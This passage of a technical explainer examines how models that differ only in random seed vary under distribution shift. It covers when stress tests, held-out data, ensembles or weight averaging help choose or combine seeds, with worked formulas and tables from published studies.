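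Not every model or task produced clear groups. Juneja and colleagues found two groups among BERTs trained to recognise duplicate questions, but only one outlier among 48 BERTs trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. RoBERTa models trained on MNLI formed no clear groups. Juneja and colleagues also note that studies of image classifiers mostly find a single basin once they match up the neurons of different networks. Separate basins therefore may not explain why ResNets differ on blur and pixelation.

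Where groups exist, they seem to form early. On the duplicate-question task, models well inside either group moved closer to that group's centre as fine-tuning continued. On MNLI, the groups largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the new final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model. Training that layer alone has essentially one solution, so every run began full fine-tuning with almost the same weights. This suggests the final layer's random starting weights help determine which strategy a model learns.

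### Why better designs tend to be better on every test

Miller and colleagues trained over 3,000 models that differed in much more than their seed, including their design, settings, training length and amount of data. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its ordinary accuracy, after transforming both with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out values near 0 and 100%. The points usually lay close to a straight line.

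| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, no pretraining | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

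In the cases examined, training for longer or on more data moved a model along the line but not away from it. Exceptions included the Camelyon17 hospital data and CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise.

These fits compare each shifted test with the ordinary one, but they also imply that shifted tests agree with one another. If two scores have positive correlations r₁ and r₂ with a third, the correlation between them is at least

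r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²) × (1 − r₂²)).

For fog and brightness, this gives a correlation of at least 0.94 if both fits hold for the same models. Among D'Amour's 50 ResNets, by contrast, brightness had no detectable correlation with any of the other corruptions.

Miller and colleagues offer a theory that can also account for the disagreement between seeds. Suppose there are two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite centres, μ and −μ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift multiplies the centres by α and the standard deviation by γ. It also moves the centres by a distance β in opposite directions along a random line Δ. Consider a linear classifier whose weights point in direction t, where t and Δ both have length 1. Working through the definitions gives

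Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × t·Δ.

Miller and colleagues prove that the t·Δ term is usually tiny when there are many dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to t. Without that term, shifted accuracy depends only on ordinary accuracy, and all the models lie on one line.

But t·Δ, like u·δ in the regression example, is a product of the shift and the model's weights. Models of different designs differ mostly in ordinary accuracy, so they rank in nearly the same order under every shift of this type. Models that differ only in seed have almost the same ordinary accuracy, so their order depends on t·Δ, which varies with the direction of the shift. Their rankings under two unrelated shifts can therefore be unrelated.

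Miller's simulation used α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and 100,000 dimensions. If σ = 1 as well, two designs with ordinary accuracies of 80% and 90% would score about 72% and 82% on the shifted data, a gap of about 10 points. By comparison, the t·Δ term would change the weaker model's score by less than 0.15 points for at least 95% of random shifts.

Real networks are not linear classifiers, but one of the theory's predictions held on real images. The line should be much straighter if the shift changes only the overall size of the variation in the inputs, not its pattern. Ordinary Gaussian noise breaks this condition because it varies equally in every direction, unlike photographs. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

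The theory also assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the models. If someone picks Δ to harm particular models, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their random-feature network, t·Δ can be large and the linear relationship can fail.

### How a correlation of 0.94 can hide one of zero

A collection of models with different designs and seeds combines both kinds of variation, as the 15 kidney-injury models did. The law of total covariance separates them:

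total covariance = covariance between the designs' averages + average covariance across seeds within a design.

Suppose the designs' average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on each of two tests and a correlation of 0.95 between the tests. Their covariance is 0.95 × 10 × 10 = 95. Within each design, scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point on each test and no correlation between the tests. This variation raises each test's variance from 100 to 100 + 1² = 101 but leaves the covariance at 95, so the overall correlation is 95/101, or about 0.94.

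If the seeds instead came in exactly the same order on both tests, with a correlation of 1, the overall figure would be 96/101 = 0.95. If they came in exactly the opposite order, it would be 94/101 = 0.93. A strong correlation across designs is therefore almost no evidence either way about seeds. This changes as the designs become more alike:

| Standard deviation between designs, in points | Overall correlation if seeds correlate at −1 | If seeds correlate at 0 | If seeds correlate at 1 |
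|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | −0.84 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

D'Amour's image models show the same effect with real scores. BiT averaged about 36 points more than ResNet-50 on pixelation and 37 points more on contrast. If we pool the 50 ResNets with the 30 BiT models and assume no correlation within either set, the correlation between the two corruptions is about 0.99. (With only two designs so far apart, it was bound to be close to either 1 or −1.)

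Both findings can therefore be true, even for the closest of Miller's fits. An R² of 0.996 leaves 0.4% of the variance unexplained. If the models' accuracies on ImageNet-V2 had a standard deviation of 10 points, they would scatter around the line by about 0.6 points, roughly nine times the true seed spread that Jordan found there. The seeds of each design could then rank in any order without noticeably changing the fit.

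## Can a stress test be used to choose which seed to deploy?

A developer choosing between designs can often rely on a single shifted test, because the better designs tend to do better on most such tests. Choosing between seeds of one design is harder. The benefit of using a stress test to pick a seed depends on how much the seeds differ under deployment conditions and how well the test predicts those differences.

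### What the best of m seeds should gain

Suppose a developer trains m models that differ only in seed, scores them on test A and deploys the winner. Compared with a seed picked at random, the winner's expected advantage on test B is

gain on B = r × (seed spread on B) × e(m).

Here r is the cross-test correlation, and e(m) is the average value of the largest of m draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the winner on A is e(m) standard deviations above the mean on A. A seed one standard deviation above the mean on A is, on average, r standard deviations above the mean on B.

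The formula assumes that the seeds are independent, that scores on A are roughly normal, and that the average score on B changes linearly with the score on A. A few failed runs would break the normality assumption. The developer also needs to estimate r, which requires scoring many seeds on both tests.

The table applies the formula to the ResNet-50 models from D'Amour and colleagues, whose scores had a spread across seeds of 2.4 percentage points on pixelated images and 0.8 on low-contrast ones. The developer chooses a seed by its score on pixelated images. All gains are in percentage points.

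| Seeds trained | e(m) | Gain on pixelation | Gain on contrast if r = 0.1 | Gain on contrast if r = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.4 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Picking the best of 50 seeds on pixelated images should raise accuracy on new pixelated images from 19.7% to about 25.1%. The same choice should raise accuracy on low-contrast images by at most half a percentage point. This limit assumes that the correlation between seeds' accuracy on the two kinds of images is no higher than 0.28, the largest value at which a confidence interval from 50 seeds would still include zero. If the correlation is slightly negative, the choice should slightly lower accuracy on low-contrast images.

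The half-point gain is an average over many such choices. Among seeds with the same pixelation score, contrast scores would still have a standard deviation of 0.77 points, so the seed chosen for its pixelation score would be worse than average on low-contrast images about one time in four.

### A small check on real models

D'Amour and colleagues report every seed's score on two stress tests of their kidney-injury models, so the formula can be checked against those scores. One changed only the recorded time of day, and the other also removed most of the blood tests. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model flags many true cases with few false alarms.

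After subtracting the average for each network type, the correlation between the two tests across the 15 models is 0.92, with a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 0.98. The spread on the second test is 0.24 points, so picking whichever of a network type's five seeds scores best on the first test should gain 0.92 × 0.24 × 1.16 = 0.26 points on the second. The actual gains for the three types were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.16.

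This is a favourable case, since the second test includes the first one's alteration and uses the same patients. The developer also didn't need a stress test, because in each network type the seed with the best ordinary scores was also the best on the harder stress test. These seeds seem to differ slightly in general quality, so a developer could find the better ones with any reasonable test.

### The winner needs a second test

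A seed's score depends partly on luck, so choosing the highest of many scores favours lucky seeds. On new examples of the same kind, the winner keeps only a fraction of its lead over the average, and that fraction is the test's reliability. For Jordan's BERT-base models, reliability on the paraphrase task was only 0.07. The best of 50 seeds would lead the average by about 1.8 points on the validation set, but by only 0.13 points on new pairs.

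The developer should therefore set some examples aside, choose a seed using the rest, and score only that seed on the examples set aside. Because those examples played no part in the choice, luck is as likely to lower the seed's score on them as to raise it. If the developer dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same examples, the second test becomes another round of selection. The two sets of examples should also share no slides, patients or templates.

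This precaution makes little difference for pixelation, because the reliability is at least 0.99 and the winning seed should keep nearly all of its 5.4 points.

### Several requirements at once

Most applications have more than one requirement. If five tests rank the seeds in unrelated ways, a seed has a 1 in 32 chance of being above the median on all five. Among 50 seeds, we would expect one or two such seeds, with a 20% chance of none. We would need about 95 seeds for a 95% chance of at least one, and every further unrelated test roughly doubles that number.

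If the scores were normally distributed and every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would rise to 1 in 6, or about eight seeds out of 50.

If the median is poor, a seed can also score above it and still be too inaccurate to deploy. None of D'Amour's ResNets, for example, reaches 50% accuracy on pixelated images.

Instead of setting a threshold for each test, the developer could choose the seed with the best average score across the tests. The average can use raw scores, or it can divide each test's scores by their spread across seeds so that every test counts equally. The table gives the expected gains, in points, from choosing among 50 ResNets, assuming that scores on the four corruptions are uncorrelated.

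| Basis for the choice | Pixelation | Contrast | Motion blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation alone | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of raw scores | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average of scores divided by seed spread | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The raw average is the right basis for choosing a seed if the four corruptions are equally common in use and only overall accuracy matters. A seed can do well on either average and still do badly on one test. If the application has minimum requirements, it makes more sense to discard every seed that fails one and then compare the averages of the rest.

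D'Amour and colleagues argue for building tests from an application's requirements instead of using standard benchmarks, partly because they found low correlations between tests. They don't measure how much a developer would gain by doing this.

### Choosing checkpoints on part of a stress test

Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment close to this kind of selection. They split each language stress test, using 80% of the examples to choose a checkpoint and 20% to measure it. From each of ten BERT-base training runs, they took the checkpoint that did best on the 80% and scored it on the 20%. For comparison, they also took the checkpoint that did best on ordinary MNLI pairs. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the seed spread in brackets.

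| Stress test | Checkpoint chosen on MNLI | Checkpoint chosen on the same stress test |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6 (1.57) | 64.3 (1.51) |
| Numerical reasoning | 41.1 (3.49) | 48.2 (2.64) |
| Word overlap | 59.9 (0.88) | 66.0 (2.70) |
| Antonyms | 62.9 (1.60) | 67.2 (1.83) |
| Negation | 55.5 (0.65) | 56.5 (0.83) |
| Spelling errors | 77.3 (0.35) | 77.4 (0.47) |
| Length mismatch | 81.9 (0.36) | 81.7 (0.34) |

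Choosing better checkpoints raised the mean by 2.7 points on HANS and by 4 to 7 points on numerical reasoning, word overlap and antonyms, but hardly changed it on spelling and length. The spread between seeds fell clearly only on numerical reasoning. It tripled on word overlap, perhaps because some runs passed through a much better checkpoint and others never did. Zhou and colleagues interpret the remaining spread as a sign that the seeds themselves produce different models, a problem that better checkpoint selection can't fix.

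The experiment chose one checkpoint within each run and kept all ten runs, so it didn't test choosing between seeds. It also used one part of each stress test to choose checkpoints and the other part to score them. If the split was random, HANS sentences from the same templates would be in both parts, and the gain of 2.7 points would show only that the chosen checkpoints do better on very similar sentences. The paper doesn't report how the checkpoints chosen on HANS did on numerical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues warn that these tests are easy to overfit, and advise against treating the improved scores as benchmark results.

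### Labelled examples from the place of use

The surest way to raise r is to choose the seed using data from the setting where the model will be deployed. Test A is then a sample of test B, so only noise lowers r, and r equals the square root of test A's reliability.

A fairly small sample can be enough to choose a seed when the seeds differ a lot. Suppose ten seeds have a true average accuracy of 70% at a new hospital, and their true accuracies have a spread of 6 points, a little less than the spread observed at Camelyon17's test hospital. Choosing with a perfect test would give an expected gain of 1.54 × 6 = 9.2 points over that average. The expected gain is at least about 5 points with 25 independent labelled examples, about 7 with 100, and 8.6 with 400. The examples would have to come from many different slides to count as independent.

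If the true spread between seeds were half a point, as it may be for some newer medical models, using 100 labeled examples to choose a seed would gain less than 0.1 points. The labels would then be more useful for deciding whether the model is good enough to deploy.

### Averaging models instead of choosing one

A developer with 50 trained models could also combine them into an *ensemble*, which averages their predictions, instead of choosing one. In the tint-and-haze example, averaging the two linear models gives leftover weights of 0.55 for tint and 0.45 for haze.

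| Model | Error added by tint | Error added by haze |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Seed 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average of the two | 0.30 | 0.20 |

On each test, the combined model does better than the two seeds on average, but worse than the better seed. A developer who knows that only tint matters should deploy seed 2. One who doesn't know which matters, or who faces both, is better off with the combined model. If the leftover weights are centred on zero, averaging M independent seeds divides the expected added error on every test by M.

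D'Amour and colleagues used their 50 ResNets to compare averaging several models' predictions with using the best single model. On ordinary ImageNet, averaging a small group beat the best single model. On the stress tests, it took a larger group, and the more the seeds differed, the larger the group had to be. On pixelated images, even averaging all 50 did not beat the best single model.

They take this as support for selecting one model over averaging many. But the comparison is biased towards selection if the best single model differs from test to test, as it seems to. A developer can deploy only one of them, and the seed that is best on pixelation is probably about average on contrast. The ensemble improved on both the stress tests and ordinary images. Its main drawback is that running 50 models takes 50 times as much computation as running one.

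Averaging the weights of several models produces a single model, so only one has to be run. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of combining ResNet-50s on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs and clip art, and the model is tested on a domain absent from its training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five datasets.

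| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, the best of 20 runs on ordinary validation data | 64.6 |
| Weights averaged along one run | 66.6 |
| Weights averaged across 20 runs | 66.8 |
| Predictions averaged across 20 runs | 67.1 |
| Weights averaged across 60 runs | 67.1 |

The first row is also a form of selection, with ordinary accuracy as test A. Averaging the same 20 runs did about 2 points better. Averaging the checkpoints of a single run, from soon after the start of training to the end, gave most of that gain. Ramé and colleagues take this method from Devansh Arpit and colleagues, who also propose an "ensemble of averages", which averages weights within each run and predictions across runs.

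Some of the benefit may come from things other than the seed, because the 20 runs also had different learning rates and other settings. Some evidence suggests that averaging weights makes results more stable. On one set of drawings and paintings, single models had a mean accuracy of 62.9% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, while models with weights averaged across runs had a mean of 67.3% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Each figure comes from only three splits of the data.

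Weight averaging works only if the models lie in the same basin. Ramé and colleagues met this condition by starting from the same pretrained weights and using similar settings. When they relaxed these conditions, the average was sometimes worse than the models that went into it. For the same reason, averaging BERTs from both of the groups that Juneja and colleagues found would probably give a poor model.

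The second limit applies to ensembles too. Ramé and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into bias, the error of the average prediction over all possible runs, and variance, which comes from differences between runs. Averaging reduces only the variance. They argue that variance dominates when the inputs differ from the training data, and that bias dominates when familiar inputs have different labels than in training. Averaging didn't help in a test of the second kind, which used coloured digits whose colours were misleading. HANS resembles that test, since most of McCoy's seeds relied on the same misleading word overlap. An average of them would probably rely on it too, but a developer with the HANS scores could pick one of the few seeds that relied on it less.

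### Training so that the seeds agree

A developer who knows the requirement could also change the training so that every seed meets it. In the linear example, adding some correctly labelled tinted photographs would bring the tint weight towards zero for every seed, but would not help with haze. Camelyon17 provides some evidence for this approach, because randomly altering the training images greatly reduced the variation between models at the test hospital.

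Another option is to remove an input, as D'Amour and colleagues did when they retrained one kidney-injury model without the time of day. It scored 0.368 on the ordinary test, compared with 0.346 to 0.366 for the earlier models, so the removal didn't appear to hurt performance. But the time of day could still be predicted from the model's internal features with 85% accuracy, because other parts of the record, such as which blood tests doctors order, vary with the hour. Removing an input therefore doesn't ensure that a model ignores the information in it. The experiment also doesn't show whether models trained this way from different seeds agree more under the stress tests.

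Training can also make seeds converge on a bad solution, as with ESIM's uniform failure on HANS. A small spread across seeds is useful only if their average performance is acceptable.

### Ranking seeds without labels

Unlabelled data from a new site are easy to collect, but labelling them is often expensive. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on such data without labels. One of them, average thresholded confidence, chooses a confidence threshold so that, on labelled ordinary data, the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. It then estimates accuracy on the new data as the share of predictions above the same threshold.

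*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation across models between estimated and true accuracy. The table shows two of the methods, the second of which uses agreement between models.

| Shifted test | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
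| ImageNet with corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays, worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Both methods work very well on corrupted images and badly on the two medical datasets. A third method, which compares the mix of predicted labels with the expected mix, reached 0.80 on Camelyon17 but −0.79 on the chest X-rays. Without labels from a new hospital, a developer has no obvious way to know which method to trust there.

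The high values don't show that these methods can rank seeds either. The models differed mostly in design or in pretrained weights, and the correlation can be 0.95 across designs even if it is zero across seeds. The collection includes three seeds for each of 19 designs on CIFAR-10, and five seeds per setting on several other datasets. Since the models are public, someone could subtract the average for each design and check whether the estimates still correlate with the true accuracies.

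For the agreement method there is a more basic reason for doubt. *Agreement-on-the-line* is the finding that, where models' ordinary and shifted accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree lie on nearly the same line. The simplest way to use it has three steps:

1. For every pair of models, measure how often they agree on ordinary data and on the new data, which needs no labels.
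2. Fit a line to these agreement rates, after transforming them with Φ⁻¹.
3. Use the line to convert each model's ordinary accuracy into an estimate for the new data.

The same line converts every model's ordinary test score into an estimated stress-test score, so if the line slopes upwards, the estimates rank the models exactly as the ordinary test does. The ordinary scores of D'Amour's ResNets had a spread of 0.1 points and no detectable correlation with their scores on pixelated images. Their estimates would therefore be nearly equal, and the order of those estimates would not help predict which model handles pixelation best.

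*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to fine-tuned models such as CLIP and GPT-2. The experiments varied the number of training epochs because a meaningful line requires models with different ordinary accuracies. Identically trained seeds lack that variation. The method also worked reliably only when the fine-tuned models started from different random final layers. When only the order of the training data differed, the models agreed too often on the new data.

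A more elaborate version of the method had an average error of 11.7% of the true value on SNLI after fine-tuning on MNLI. That is much larger than a typical difference between seeds on such a test, so the error could change their order unless it is the same for every seed.

Choosing seeds by their agreement with the majority can even favour the wrong ones. McCoy's models were right on only about 28% of the HANS examples with misleading lexical overlap. On those examples, a seed that usually agreed with the majority was usually wrong, and a developer would want the seeds that disagreed most.

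### When choosing a seed is worthwhile

A stress test is a good way to choose a seed when one known condition matters, the seeds differ widely under it, and the developer has a reliable test for it. This is true of pixelated images for the ResNets and of misleading lexical overlap for McCoy's BERTs. The selected model takes no more compute to run than the others. Training the candidates also takes little compute when they are fine-tuned from one pretrained model, and a developer who has already trained several loses nothing by testing them all. Testing also catches seeds that perform very badly, which matters more in some applications than finding the best one.

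Selecting a seed by stress test is a poor substitute for knowing the conditions of use. In the genetics experiment from D'Amour and colleagues, the standard choice of variants produced the best of 1,000 models on the British test group, but not on the non-British group. The correlation between performance on the two groups was about 0.135, so the formula predicts that the best model on the British group would be only 0.44 standard deviations above average on the non-British group. About a third of the other models would do better there.

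The developer also has to repeat the choice whenever they retrain the model. There is no particular reason to expect a seed that gave a good model on last year's data to give one on this year's, so a team that updates its model every month has to do the extra training runs every month.

A better design often helps more than a better seed. The best of 50 ResNets should reach about 25% on pixelated images, while an average BiT model reaches 55.5%, though it is much larger and pretrained on far more data. It therefore makes sense to choose the design and training data first and the seed last, using examples from where the model will be used if any are available. If the developer doesn't know what conditions the model will be used in, averaging several models is safer, because its benefit doesn't depend on picking the right test.
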